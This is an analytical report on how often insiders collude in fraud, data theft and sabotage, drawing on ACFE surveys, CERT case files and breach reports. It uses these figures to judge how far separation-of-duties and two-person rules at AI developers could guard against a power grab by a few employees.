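# Collusion among insiders in theft, fraud and sabotage, and what it means for separation of duties at AI developers

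## Why the number of people an offence needs matters

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. Banks, government agencies, armed forces and software companies all use it, largely to guard against their own staff. Locks do little to stop insiders, who already have authorised access to an organisation's money, property, information or systems. If one dishonest employee can carry out a theft alone, the organisation has to trust everybody with access. Dividing the task so that a theft takes two people means that it requires collusion, in which two or more people, at least one of them an insider, knowingly work together in the same offence. The would-be thief must then find a partner, who will know about the theft.

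How much protection separation of duties gives depends on how people behave, and the long record of theft, fraud and sabotage is evidence of how they do.

### A payment that takes two employees

In a company that pays its suppliers by bank transfer, one employee might enter each payment and a second approve it, with no money moving until both have acted. A clerk who invents a supplier and enters its invoice still needs the second employee's approval to get the money. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a similar example from payroll, in which the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare one.

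Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, worked through a stricter version. A clerk prepares a payment voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque, so a fraud takes three colluders. Clerks may swap jobs between vouchers, provided nobody performs two steps on the same one. A supervisor may prepare a voucher for an absent clerk but may not then approve it. With paper forms, these rules depend on employees refusing to process an improper voucher. Sandhu proposed that the computer store with each voucher the names of the people who had handled it, and block them from taking another step on it. Where a program approves vouchers instead of a supervisor, he wanted the same separation among the programmers, so that no single programmer could alter all three steps.

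The two-person rule is a form of separation of duties in which two authorised people, who may have the same job, must be present or must approve. NIST's stricter standard for guarding sensitive material, *two-person control*, calls for continuous surveillance by at least two people, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. That ability is easy to overlook as a requirement, but without it the second person adds little beyond a signature.

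Larger groups often use k-of-n approval, in which any k of n authorised people must approve an action before it goes through. In 1979, Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* showed how to build this rule into a secret key, so that enforcement does not depend on people obeying it. The secret is a number. A dealer picks a random polynomial of degree k − 1 whose value at zero is that number, and gives each of the n people one point on the curve. Any k points determine the curve and therefore the secret. With only k − 1 points, every possible value of the secret remains equally likely. For k = 2, the curve is a straight line, and one point gives no information about where the line crosses the vertical axis.

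Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques with such a key and requires three executives' shares for each signature. A dishonest executive then needs at least two accomplices. Requiring every executive's share would be safer, but any one of them could then hold up every payment. Raising n gives a dishonest executive more potential accomplices. He has six pairs to choose from if five executives hold shares and thirty-six if ten do, though he still needs only two people. One person can also hold several shares. In a variant that Shamir also described, the president holds three, so the three-share rule prevents everyone in the company except the president from signing alone.

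These controls offer only a narrow guarantee. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper on computer protection, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005), says that when different people hold the keys to a two-key lock, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat it. The guarantee does not cover two breaches of trust. The US security requirement reproduced in CSF Tools' *Separation of Duties* aims only to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal managers, likewise says that separating duties cannot absolutely prevent managers from overriding controls, because employees may act together.

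### Two claims about people

The case for separation of duties depends on collusion being either rare or short-lived. These are separate claims, but people who defend the controls often treat them as one.

The recruitment claim is that partners are hard to find, so few groups form. A thief has to guess which colleague might agree and then raise the subject, and a colleague who refuses becomes a witness. The CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018), from a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, states as a general truth that employees are less likely to act maliciously if they must collaborate with another employee. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a standard for state agencies, goes further and calls collusion "much less likely" than misconduct by one person. Neither document gives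 a figure for the claim, which is a little surprising in CERT's case because its researchers had a collection of more than 1,500 insider cases they could have counted.

Some organisations try to make collusion harder by choosing who the second person is. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces US federal guidance that suggests rotating dual-authorisation duties among staff to reduce the risk of collusion. The bodies that run the internet's naming system use outsiders. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, respected members of the technical community take part in the ceremonies that create and use the system's master cryptographic key, and people directly affiliated with the operators may not serve as representatives. Two strangers with different employers would presumably find it harder to collude than two friends in the same office, though a rule that only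 requires two people would allow either pair.

The leak claim is that groups give themselves away, so investigators catch them early. Each extra member can boast, quarrel, panic or confess. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, retells the Great Gold Robbery of 1855, which supports the claim that groups leak but not that they are caught early. A career criminal and his contacts inside a railway company stole gold from safes that each needed two different keys. Nobody had caught them sixteen months later, when the ringleader confessed as revenge against one of his partners, far too late to protect the gold.

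Other groups last much longer. The CERT National Insider Threat Center describes a clerk at a US motor-vehicle department and three accomplices who sold more than a thousand fraudulent driving licences over more than five years. At least two of the four were insiders, one who took the money in the car park and another who processed the applicant indoors. Any of their customers could have talked. The scheme ended when investigators put the office under surveillance.

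One anecdote on each side can't settle the question, but together they show why it matters how early a leak comes. If a fraud takes a little money every month, a leak after a year still prevents later losses. A leak helps against a single irreversible act only if it comes beforehand, while the group is still recruiting or planning, so the argument about such acts depends mostly on the recruitment claim. The following sections test the two claims separately because either could be true without the other.

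### Who has to be in on it

Suppose the company in the example has paid a supplier that does not exist. This could have happened in several different ways, and reports of insider crime do not always distinguish between them.

The clerk and the approver may have agreed to split the money. This is insider-insider collusion, in which both people have authorised access to the victim organisation. It is the only kind of collusion that directly defeats a rule requiring two insiders, because both approvals are genuine and the payment goes through even though the control works as designed. The partner must still have the permission the first insider lacks, so two clerks who can enter payments but not approve them are no more able to steal the money than one.

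Insider-outsider collusion is collusion between an insider and someone without authorised access, such as a vendor, customer, relative or criminal group. A clerk might work with a cousin who opens a false supplier's bank account but cannot approve anything. In a case from the CERT National Insider Threat Center's guide, a senior analyst at a financial institution copied mortgage applicants' records every Sunday for two years and sold more than two million of them with the help of an outsider who had a long criminal history. Only the analyst had access, so if the firm had required a second employee to approve each copy, the outsider could not have helped the analyst get that approval.

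However, outsiders can coerce the second insider. Pedersen opens his history with the 1983 robbery of the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow. An employee told the robbers which two guards each knew part of the vault combination, and the robbers threatened the guards' lives until they gave in. In Belfast in 2004, a gang took hostage relatives of two Northern Bank officials who both held vault keys, and the officials let the gang take £26.5 million. Coercion can look much like collusion from the outside. Police later arrested one of the officials on suspicion of being part of the plot, and a court found him not guilty.

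A third possibility in the payment case is that the approver was an unwitting participant, someone whose action an offence needed but who did not know its purpose. Nobody recruits this person, so they cannot refuse to join the scheme or confess to it later. Several people can honestly approve the same wrong payment. In August 2020 Citibank, acting as agent on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to pay $7.8 million in interest and instead paid off the $894 million loan, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022). The bank had a "six-eye" procedure: one person entered the payment, another checked it and a third, more senior, approved it. JD Supra's *Too Complex to Succeed* quotes the court's finding that all three wrongly believed they had set the software to hold back the principal. Nobody was stealing, but a dishonest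 employee who can count on that sort of approval can defeat a three-person rule without colluding with anyone. Neither the recruitment claim nor the leak claim covers that case.

Finally, a silent bystander is a colleague who works out what is going on and keeps quiet, but takes no part in the offence. The bystander supplies no approval and so does not help defeat the rule. But the bystander's silence weakens the leak claim, which assumes that people who know will sooner or later talk. Someone who merely notices something odd is not a silent bystander. The mortgage analyst's employer, for example, saw that he was coming in outside normal hours and took him for a hard worker.

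### Two traps in reading the numbers

Studies of insider crime may count cases or people, and the choice can change whether most of it appears to be solo or collusive. Suppose that, of ten frauds, seven were each committed by one employee alone, two by an employee working with an outside supplier, and one by a ring of four employees. Counted by case, three in ten involved collusion. Counted by person, eight of the fifteen offenders, including the two suppliers, acted with somebody else. For a two-person rule, the more important figure is the share of cases in which insiders colluded with each other, which is one in ten. The same ten frauds can therefore be reported as 53 per cent, 30 per cent or 10 per cent collusive, and a reader who does not know what was counted cannot compare any of these figures with one from another study.

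Those figures also don't show how many people each offence *needed*. The ring of four may have formed because a control required several signatures, or because four friends wanted to share the proceeds of an offence that any of them could have committed alone. Only groups of the first kind are direct evidence of what happens when a rule forces a thief to recruit accomplices.

The other trap is harder to avoid because nearly all the data come from detected-case samples, which contain only offences that somebody discovered. The *Report to the Nations* (2018), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), drew on 2,690 frauds that examiners had investigated. The association acknowledged that no one knows how much fraud goes undetected and that its own cases are only a tiny fraction of the total.

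The share of groups among known cases matches their true share only if investigators find solo and group offences at the same rate, and there is no reason to assume they do. Suppose individuals commit eighty frauds in a year and groups commit twenty, so the true share of groups is 20 per cent. Investigators uncover forty of the solo frauds. If group members are bad at keeping secrets, investigators might also uncover eighteen of the group frauds, and groups would make up 31 per cent of the 58 known cases. If group members instead cover for one another, perhaps because the person who should have raised the alarm is one of them, investigators might uncover only five group frauds, and groups would make up 11 per cent of the 45 known cases.

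The two claims are hard to test separately using detected cases, because the share that involve groups depends on both how often groups form and how often they are caught. A low share could mean that partners are hard to recruit, as the recruitment claim predicts, or that groups are common but good at keeping quiet. A high share could mean that partners are easy to find, or only that groups are easy to catch. Figures for duration, the time from the start of an offence to its detection, are also incomplete because they leave out offences that are never discovered.

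Even a complete record of offences, including undetected ones, would leave out those that people considered but never attempted. A clerk might think of inventing a supplier, realise that the approver would have to be in on it, and drop the idea. If separation of duties works as its defenders believe, this deterrence is its main effect.

The number of people an offence needs now matters at companies that develop advanced AI, because some proposals for preventing a power grab there would make certain actions require several employees. A power grab is an illegitimate attempt by one person or a small group to take control of an organisation or a state. Requiring several employees helps only to the extent that it is hard to find willing colleagues and keep them quiet.

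## Surveys of fraud investigators: about half of cases involve more than one person

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) is the latest edition of a survey, run every two years, in which fraud investigators describe employees who defrauded their employers. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. One person acted alone in 51 per cent of the cases, two people worked together in 18 per cent, and three or more in 31 per cent.

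The figure of about half includes outside accomplices as well as colleagues, and the way examiners choose which case to report probably favours groups. It is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears against the claim that partners are hard to recruit, and against the Missouri standard's description of collusion as "much less likely" than misconduct by one person.

### How examiners choose their cases

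For the 2026 edition, certified fraud examiners filled in an online questionnaire between July and September 2025. Each described the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use fewer than a quarter of them.

Most respondents (59 per cent) investigate fraud inside one organisation, and only 17 per cent work in law enforcement. The survey therefore includes cases that court records miss, since victims referred only 54 per cent of the cases to law enforcement. But the sample leans towards employers that use professional fraud examiners. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) warns that some of its findings probably reflect which kinds of organisation hire examiners rather than how much fraud each kind suffers.

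Asking examiners for their largest recent case is a more serious problem, because group frauds tend to cause larger losses and so are more likely to be chosen. Suppose an examiner has investigated five frauds, one of them by a group. If groups stole no more than individuals, the group fraud would be the largest one time in five. But in the 2026 survey, the median loss was about four times as high for groups ($224,000) as for individuals ($55,000). If losses follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with roughly the spread in the published figures, the group fraud would be the largest about 37 per cent of the time. Groups would then account for 37 per cent of the cases in the survey despite committing only 20 per cent of the frauds.

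That is only a rough guide, because the published losses were already selected in the same way. The distortion would be larger for the 29 per cent of respondents who had investigated more than 20 frauds in two years, and there would be none for those who had investigated only one.

The requirement to know who was responsible could instead lower the figure, because the examiner will report a case as the work of one person if investigators never learn of an accomplice.

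### How often a second employee took part

An accomplice directly defeats a two-person rule only if they are also an insider. ACFE asked examiners who else had taken part. The answers were other employees (48 per cent), vendors (29 per cent), customers (11 per cent) and others (12 per cent), but ACFE does not state what these are percentages of. They add up to 100, which suggests that each collusive case was counted once, under one kind of accomplice. If so, a second employee took part in about 24 per cent of all cases (48 per cent of the 49 per cent that involved collusion).

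The assumption could be wrong, because a ring of two employees and a vendor belongs in two categories. If the percentages are shares of all the answers examiners gave, employees took part in more than 48 per cent of the groups. If examiners named an average of 1.25 kinds of accomplice per case, for example, a second employee would have taken part in 60 per cent of the groups and 29 per cent of all cases. It seems fair to estimate that a second employee took part in a quarter of all cases, or perhaps a little more.

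That is still a lot of colluding colleagues, and it is evidence against the idea that employees almost never find a partner at work. It does not give the odds that a particular thief will find one, though, because the survey leaves out employees who gave up or were refused. The published figures also don't show how many accomplices could give an approval that the first employee could not.

### Schemes, industries and regions

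Between 52 and 62 per cent of the 2026 cases involved more than one person in each of four kinds of fraud: corruption, financial statement fraud, theft of stock and other noncash assets, and register disbursements, in which an employee takes money from a till by recording false refunds or cancelled sales. For some of these offences, the number of people involved has little to do with controls. For example, a bribe needs one person to pay it and another to take it, however the employer divides up tasks.

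Among industries with at least 50 cases, collusion was most common in manufacturing (63 per cent), followed by agriculture and energy (62 per cent each), technology (54 per cent) and transport and warehousing (53 per cent). The technology figure is based on about 90 cases, so it could be off by ten percentage points in either direction by chance.

The differences between regions are larger. In the United States and Canada, about 33 per cent of cases involved collusion, the lowest share of the eight regions in the survey. Western Europe had the second lowest, at 43 per cent, and Sub-Saharan Africa and Southern Asia had the highest, between 65 and 72 per cent. The United States and Canada supplied 43 per cent of the cases, so the overall share of 49 per cent implies an average of about 61 per cent in the rest of the world.

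If the mix of accomplices is the same in the United States and Canada as elsewhere, a second employee took part in only about 16 per cent of cases there. The overall finding that half of all frauds are collusive is the wrong figure for an American employer to use.

Corruption explains little of the gap, although it featured in only 33 per cent of American and Canadian cases, compared with 45 per cent worldwide. If 62 per cent of corruption cases were collusive, the top of the range above, then about 38 per cent of the other cases must have been collusive too. At those rates, a region with the American and Canadian share of corruption would have collusion in about 46 per cent of its cases, far above the actual collusion rate of 33 per cent.

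Differences in controls might explain some of the rest. Among the victim organisations, 95 per cent of those in Southern Asia and 89 per cent of those in Sub-Saharan Africa had an internal audit department, against 70 per cent in the United States and Canada. The three regions ranked in the same order for management review of accounts and transactions. If such checks stop lone thieves more often than groups, organisations that adopt them will suffer fewer frauds, but a larger share of the remaining frauds will be collusive. A high share of groups could then be a sign that controls work. But the regions differ in many other ways, including which employers hire examiners, and the survey offers no way to separate these causes.

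### The figures since 2016

The share of cases with more than one perpetrator was 47 per cent in the 2016 edition, according to a chart that ACFE published in 2024. It has stayed fairly close to half since then, though it rose noticeably in 2022 before falling back.

| Edition | Usable cases | One person | Two people | Three or more | Median loss, one person | Median loss, two people | Median loss, three or more |
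|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,690 | 52% | 19% | 30% | $74,000 | $150,000 | $339,000 |
| 2020 | 2,504 | 49% | 18% | 33% | $90,000 | $105,000 | $350,000 |
| 2022 | 2,110 | 42% | 20% | 38% | $57,000 | $145,000 | $219,000 |
| 2024 | 1,921 | 46% | 18% | 36% | $75,000 | $135,000 | $329,000 |
| 2026 | 2,402 | 51% | 18% | 31% | $55,000 | $125,000 | $324,000 |

The share of cases involving pairs hardly changed. Nearly all of the change came from groups of three or more, whose share rose from 30 to 38 per cent and then fell to 31. With around 2,000 cases in each edition, chance would normally shift a percentage by about two points either way, so the rise and fall probably reflect real changes in the sample, though not necessarily in how employees behave.

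ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022) presented the rise as part of a longer trend of fraudsters collaborating more. The share of cases with more than one perpetrator rose from 42 per cent in 2012 to 58 per cent in 2022. Over the same decade, the share of cases involving corruption rose from 33 to 50 per cent. At the rough rates of collusion used earlier (62 per cent of cases with corruption, 38 per cent of those without), the growth in corruption would account for about 4 of the 16 points.

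A change in the questionnaire may explain some more of the rise. In 2018 and 2020, ACFE let examiners add a second case after describing their largest one. Later descriptions of the method don't mention this option. Second cases would usually have been smaller, and therefore more often the work of one person, so dropping them would have raised the share of cases involving groups in 2022.

The fall since 2022 also has a partial explanation. The United States and Canada supplied 36 per cent of the cases in 2022 and 43 per cent in 2026. At the 2026 regional rates, that shift alone would account for about two points of the nine-point fall in the world figure. Corruption also became slightly less common, which might explain another point. Most of the fall remains unexplained, and a forecast from this series would be unreliable. The series does show that the finding of roughly half doesn't depend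 on one unusual year.

### Why groups cost their employers more

In every edition since 2018, larger groups have caused larger median losses, but the ranges overlap a good deal. In 2026, the middle half of solo frauds cost between $12,000 and $250,000, compared with $35,000 to $580,000 for pairs and $65,000 to $1.6 million for groups of three or more.

ACFE has suggested in every edition since 2018 that groups take more because they can get around separated duties and independent checks. This is plausible, and it would mean that the controls limit what one person can steal. If it were the main reason, though, we would expect the largest losses when employees collude with each other, because only another insider can supply a missing approval. But in the 2026 figures, the median loss was lower when the accomplices were other employees ($200,000) than when they were vendors ($240,000) or customers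 ($372,000).

Outsiders can defeat other kinds of check, for instance when a supplier assures an auditor that a false invoice is genuine. So the figures count against the idea that groups bypass separation of duties, but they do not rule out that groups bypass other controls.

Examiners also named the main weakness that allowed each fraud. It was a lack of internal controls in 33 per cent of cases, an override of existing controls in 19 per cent, and a lack of management review in 18 per cent. Where the main problem was a missing control, a group had less to bypass and may have formed for some other reason. ACFE does not break down these weaknesses by size of group, which would be a much better test of whether people collude to get around controls.

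Another explanation is that groups steal more because they have to share. A clerk who would risk his job for $55,000 may not do it for half that, so a pair would need to take $110,000. The median for pairs in 2026 was $125,000, or $62,500 each. Over the five editions in the table, pairs took between 1.2 and 2.5 times as much as individuals, and the average was almost exactly double. Groups of three or more took about 4 to 6 times as much as individuals. Sharing alone could explain that if the typical large group had four to six members, but the survey puts all groups of three or more in a single category.

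The arithmetic fits surprisingly well but is weak evidence about motive. An employer's loss is often much larger than the thieves' gain. If a purchasing manager takes a $10,000 bribe to approve a contract that is overpriced by $200,000, most of the money goes to the supplier. The survey also doesn't show that group members split the proceeds equally or set out to earn a particular sum. A large fraud may also require more people, in which case the size of the opportunity determines the size of the group.

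The groups took more per month. The length of the frauds does not help explain the gap, since the median in 2026 was 12 months for individuals, pairs and larger groups alike.

Reporting only each examiner's largest case probably narrows the difference in losses between solo and group frauds, because a solo fraud has to be unusually large to get into the survey. It cannot have created the difference, because if solo and group frauds were equally costly, they would still be equally costly among the largest cases.

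The type of scheme contributes to the higher losses in group cases. Financial statement fraud and corruption, both of which often involve groups, had median losses of $1 million and $150,000 in 2026, compared with $100,000 for asset misappropriation, the category that covers ordinary theft. For financial statement fraud, examiners report the amount by which the accounts were wrong rather than an amount stolen, so executives who overstate profits by $5 million appear in the data as having caused a $5 million loss. Financial statement frauds raise the figures for groups, although they make up only 6 per cent of the sample.

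Seniority may matter more than group size. In 2018, ACFE found collusion in 66 per cent of frauds by owners and executives and 45 per cent of frauds by everyone else. The median loss was $850,000 for frauds by owners and executives and $100,000 for the rest. Since owners and executives committed 19 per cent of the frauds, they must have accounted for about a quarter of the group cases but only an eighth of the solo ones. Part of the higher loss in group cases therefore comes from the involvement of senior people, who can reach more money and have more power to override checks. Seniority probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because people below that rank committed three-quarters of the group frauds. The same edition compared long-serving and newer fraudsters of equal rank, but its discussion of collusion doesn't compare group and solo frauds in this way, so the share of the gap that comes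 from group size itself is unknown.

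## Prosecuted computer-related cases: most insiders acted alone

CERT's researchers published a count of how often insiders collude, though not in CERT's guide. The count covers fraud, sabotage and theft of information, and draws on case files, most of them from US federal prosecutions. Of the insiders whose files show whether they had accomplices, about 70 per cent acted alone and 13 per cent worked with another insider.

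### How CERT built its case files

CERT, part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, began collecting cases with the US Secret Service in 2001. According to Appendix D of *The CERT Guide to Insider Threat*, the collection grew to more than 700 cases, and a US court had found the insider guilty in each. Miller (2021), in *Spotlight on Insider Fraud in the Financial Services Industry*, put the total at over 1,600 incidents.

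According to *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), a trained coder enters each case in the database under fixed headings, using the case file, press reports, court databases and sometimes interviews with the investigators. A second coder checks the entry against the original documents. The software flags blank fields, so the coder must either find the answer or mark it as unknown. This should keep missing answers from being recorded as "no", but a coder could still reasonably conclude that an insider acted alone because the court papers mention nobody else.

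Prosecuted cases offer more dependable facts but a less typical sample. Cummings and colleagues note that many insiders are never charged because the cases are hard to prove, the sums may be small, sentences are often mild, and employers dislike the publicity. Employers are more willing to call the police when the loss is large or when they need someone with the power to search and arrest. Both conditions are probably more common when a group is involved, especially one with outside members, whom an employer cannot question or dismiss. This probably makes collusion look more common than it is, while undiscovered accomplices, as in ACFE's survey, make it look less common.

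### Three in ten had an accomplice

*Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (Software Engineering Institute, 2019) gives the fullest count. It covers US cases of fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property and misuse, excluding cases that were dismissed or settled. Of 1,105 insiders, 683 had no accomplice, 171 worked only with outsiders, 61 only with other insiders, and 67 with both. The coders could not tell for the remaining 123.

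The institute calculates its percentages from a total that includes insiders for whom collusion is unknown, so the percentages slightly understate collusion among the rest. (The percentages also imply a total of about 1,117 insiders, twelve more than the chart contains, but the difference is too small to matter.) Among the 982 insiders whose situation is known, 299 (30 per cent) colluded with somebody. About 24 per cent worked with an outsider and 13 per cent with another insider, with 67 insiders counted in both groups. Even if all 123 insiders in the unknown group had an accomplice, the share who colluded would rise only to 38 per cent.

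These are shares of insiders, and the shares of cases could be lower. If all 128 insiders who worked with a colleague did so in pairs, and both members of each pair are in the database, they would represent only 64 cases, and colleagues would have colluded in 7 per cent of cases instead of 13. Larger rings would lower the figure further. But if CERT usually recorded only one insider per case, the share of cases would be close to 13 per cent.

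ACFE's figure for collusion is close to CERT's 30 per cent when the comparison is limited to North America. In ACFE's 2026 survey, 33 per cent of fraud cases in the United States and Canada involved more than one person, compared with about half worldwide. A second employee took part in roughly 16 per cent of the US and Canadian cases. The match with CERT is partly luck, since ACFE counts cases, covers only fraud and asks examiners about their largest case. Still, the two different methods suggest that colleagues colluded in roughly 7 to 16 per cent of known offences in the region.

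### Financial firms: one purely internal partnership in 67 cases

Cummings and colleagues studied a smaller set of cases in more detail, using Secret Service files on fraud against US organisations, mostly in banking and finance, since 2005. They included only cases in which the offender used a computer system, which excluded bank tellers who just took cash from a drawer. They had 67 cases with a malicious insider and, for comparison, 13 frauds by outsiders alone.

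The insider acted alone in 40 of the 67 insider cases. Nine insiders worked only with outsiders, one only with another insider, and three with both. In the other 14 cases, it is unclear from the files whether the insider had an accomplice. The 13 cases of collusion are 19 per cent of the 67 insider cases and 25 per cent of the 53 in which it is known whether the insider had an accomplice. The study describes them as 16 per cent of all insider cases, but that is their share of all 80 cases, including 13 in which no insider took part.

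Four of the 53 cases (8 per cent) involved more than one insider. One group consisted only of insiders, and the other three also included at least one outsider. The study's summary includes only the first group in its count of one case of collusion with other insiders. In one mixed group, several call-centre employees passed customer records to an outsider, with losses of more than $2.2 million.

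The one purely internal case appears to have been a theft of intellectual property rather than a fraud. Two programmers who wanted to work for a competitor had access to different material, and they combined what they could reach. The researchers kept the case in the sample because financial firms worried about that sort of theft. It is a small example of a thief needing a partner because access was divided, and finding one.

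Most of the other offenders had no such need. In 52 of the 80 cases, they used access that the organisation had given them, either at the time or earlier. The high share of lone offenders is therefore weak evidence for the recruitment claim. A loan processor who can increase her own loan has no reason to approach a colleague, so her case is no evidence of how a colleague would have answered.

The same point may explain why managers rarely colluded. They committed 31 of the 61 insider frauds for which the files give the offender's position, but only one of the 13 collusive cases involved a manager, who ran a bank branch and sold customers' account details to an identity thief. In ACFE's 2018 survey, by contrast, collusion was more common among owners and executives than among other employees. However, ACFE's cases include bribery and false accounts, which often require several people, whereas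 Cummings and colleagues studied thefts through computer systems, where a manager's own authority may be enough.

Cummings and colleagues found that managers involved junior staff in their frauds largely without the juniors' knowledge, so these cases do not count as collusive. Miller gives a similar example of a currency trader who was not a manager. He persuaded co-workers not to track and validate his trades, and a court later ordered him to pay $700 million in restitution. His employer already had people who were supposed to check the trades, though an employer looking at such a case might conclude that it needed a second person to do so.

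Other people may know about an offence even when the insider acts alone. In an earlier study of 23 banking and finance incidents, summarised by Cummings and colleagues, someone other than the insider knew about the offence before or during it in 85 per cent of cases. Some of those people may have been accomplices, but if collusion was anywhere near as rare as in the later files, many were bystanders who stayed silent, which counts against the leak claim.

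### Why CERT has also given much higher figures

In September 2011, CERT's chief scientist told a US House subcommittee that almost half of malicious insiders in financial services had colluded with outsiders and that a third had recruited other insiders (Shannon, 2011, *Testimony of Dr. Gregory E. Shannon*). The corresponding figures from the study that Cummings and colleagues published ten months later are much lower, at 23 per cent and 8 per cent of the cases in which the answer is known. With 53 cases, chance would normally move the 23 per cent by no more than about 11 points either way, so chance can't account for the gap.

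Shannon drew on a database with 147 financial-sector cases, which included sabotage and theft of intellectual property, while the 2012 study used Secret Service fraud files from 2005 onwards. Cummings and colleagues acknowledged that their low figure departed from CERT's earlier findings and recalled several rings of insiders among the older cases, including one that issued fraudulent identity cards at a government agency. Shannon also reported that organised crime was involved in about a tenth of CERT's fraud cases.

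What the insiders were stealing probably also affected whether they colluded. In Miller's figures, 148 of 274 fraud cases that targeted personal information involved collusion (54 per cent), compared with 117 of 526 that targeted something else, mainly money, accounting records and payment systems (22 per cent). Someone who moves money into their own account already has what they wanted, but a list of customers' details is worth little without a buyer or somebody willing to impersonate the customers. In the 2012 study, seven of the nine cases with only outside accomplices involved the sale of personal information.

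Even so, a different mix of targets could not by itself produce Shannon's figures. At Miller's rates, about four-fifths of the cases would have to involve personal information for the share with any accomplice to approach half. In the 2012 study, 20 of the 67 cases involved personal information.

A difference in what the researchers counted could explain more, particularly for collusion between colleagues. Shannon gave shares of insiders, whereas the 2012 chart is based on cases. If 90 frauds had one insider each and ten involved rings of five, colleagues would have worked together in 10 per cent of the frauds, but 36 per cent of the insiders would belong to a ring. A few large rings among the older cases could therefore have produced Shannon's "third". His testimony doesn't include the underlying counts, so there is no way to check.

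Shannon's figures and the institute's 2019 count could both be accurate. If the 147 financial-sector cases had one insider each and all remained in the later collection, they would account for roughly 70 of the 238 insiders who colluded with outsiders and 49 of the 128 who colluded with colleagues. Among the remaining insiders, about 20 per cent would have colluded with outsiders and 9 per cent with colleagues. The 2019 count is still the better estimate of how often insiders collude in general, because it is much larger, covers many industries and includes the underlying numbers.

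People often quote another high figure, 48 per cent, from a 2016 post on CERT's blog, *The Frequency and Impact of Insider Collusion*. Whatever it measured, it is not the share of insiders with accomplices in the 2019 count, which was at most 38 per cent.

### Newer figures from breach reports and court filings

Verizon, the US telecoms company, reports a far lower figure than any of CERT's in its yearly analysis of data breaches. The *2026 DBIR* covers 766 confirmed breaches in which people misused their legitimate access, and more than one kind of actor took part in 1 per cent of them.

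That figure leaves out collusion between insiders, the kind that matters most for a two-person rule. Verizon sorts people into insiders, outsiders and business partners, and counts a breach as having "multiple" actors only if it involves more than one of these groups. Two employees who steal data together are both insiders, so their breach would not be counted as "multiple".

Many of the breaches also would not have required an accomplice. In 60 per cent, the motive was convenience, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Even if all the breaches with several kinds of actor were among the other 40 per cent, they would make up only about 3 per cent of that group. The share may be low partly because investigators can see data leaving a company without learning who eventually received it. The overall share also varies between editions. In the 2023 edition,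 Verizon put it at 7 per cent and described those breaches as collusion.

CERT's files remain the main source on the share of insiders who had accomplices. A newer study of court records could in principle provide a better comparison, but neither of the two accounts cited here gives that share. This Week Health's *Insider Threats Often Originate with Top Executives, According to Large-scale Analyses* describes the study, in which the security analyst Michael Robinson examined 1,000 instances of misconduct and 15,000 legal cases. He found that the offenders were often executives and high-performing employees rather than disgruntled ones. OffSeq's *Inside the Data on Insider Threats*, a summary from October 2025, adds that he spent 14 months on the filings.

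### Fraud, theft of intellectual property and sabotage

Miller reports that fraud involves collusion more often than other insider offences do. The table compares her fraud figures with the two other CERT counts, leaving out unknowns.

| Who the insider worked with | All offences, 2019 (982 insiders) | Fraud, 2021 | Financial sector, 2012 (53 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 66% | 75% |
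| Outsiders only | 17% | 21% | 17% |
| Other insiders only | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| Both | 7% | 8% | 6% |

The difference between fraud and all offences comes entirely from collusion with outsiders. In both columns, 13 per cent of insiders worked with a colleague. Since fraud is part of the total, the other offences together must have had roughly the same rate of collusion between colleagues, though the two counts are two years apart. On these numbers, an employer has no reason to worry more about a second dishonest insider in fraud than in other offences.

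The rate of collusion of any kind among insiders who did not commit fraud depends on how much of the 2019 count was fraud. About 27 per cent of these insiders had accomplices if fraud made up half the count, and about 20 per cent if it made up three-quarters. They include people who stole intellectual property, misused systems or committed sabotage, and the published totals do not separate them.

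Some thefts of intellectual property involve partners. The two programmers described above are one example, and the Software Engineering Institute counted 29 insiders, across all offences, whom competitors had recruited or induced. Competitors can use stolen designs or source code, and two employees who plan to leave for the same new employer both stand to gain from the theft.

Sabotage usually yields no proceeds to share, so an insider has less to offer a partner. Of the 51 insiders the institute identified as showing signs of being disgruntled, 34 had committed sabotage. A 2005 study of sabotage, discussed in Schneier's *Insider Threats* (2005), found that a negative event at work had triggered most of the insiders' actions in 62 per cent of cases. A colleague may sympathise with a grudge, but of the three offences, sabotage probably involved collusion least often. CERT's totals do not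 prove this, because if sabotage was rare in the files, its rate of collusion could have been high without much effect on the total.

Schneier complained that the researchers had looked only at attacks that somebody noticed, and pointed out that a disrupted network is much easier to notice than a theft. The record of sabotage is therefore more complete than the record of theft. An employer can lose customer data for years without realising it, but will usually know when its servers stop working, however many people were responsible.

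One of Miller's cases shows how much damage a lone saboteur could do. A systems administrator at a financial firm complained to his supervisor about a reduced bonus, then planted destructive code that hit 2,000 servers at headquarters and 370 in branch offices. He had also bet that the company's share price would fall, but it did not. The firm lost more than $3 million and, according to Miller, never fully recovered. The administrator's job gave him access to all those machines, so he did not need a colleague's help.

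## Thefts and sabotage at heavily guarded sites

Most of the insiders in CERT's files could commit their offence alone, so they had little reason to look for a partner. Vaults, armoured cars and nuclear plants ought to be a better test of the claim that controls push thieves into recruiting one another, because an employee there usually has to get past guards, alarms and colleagues. If the claim is right, groups should be more common at these sites than in ordinary offices.

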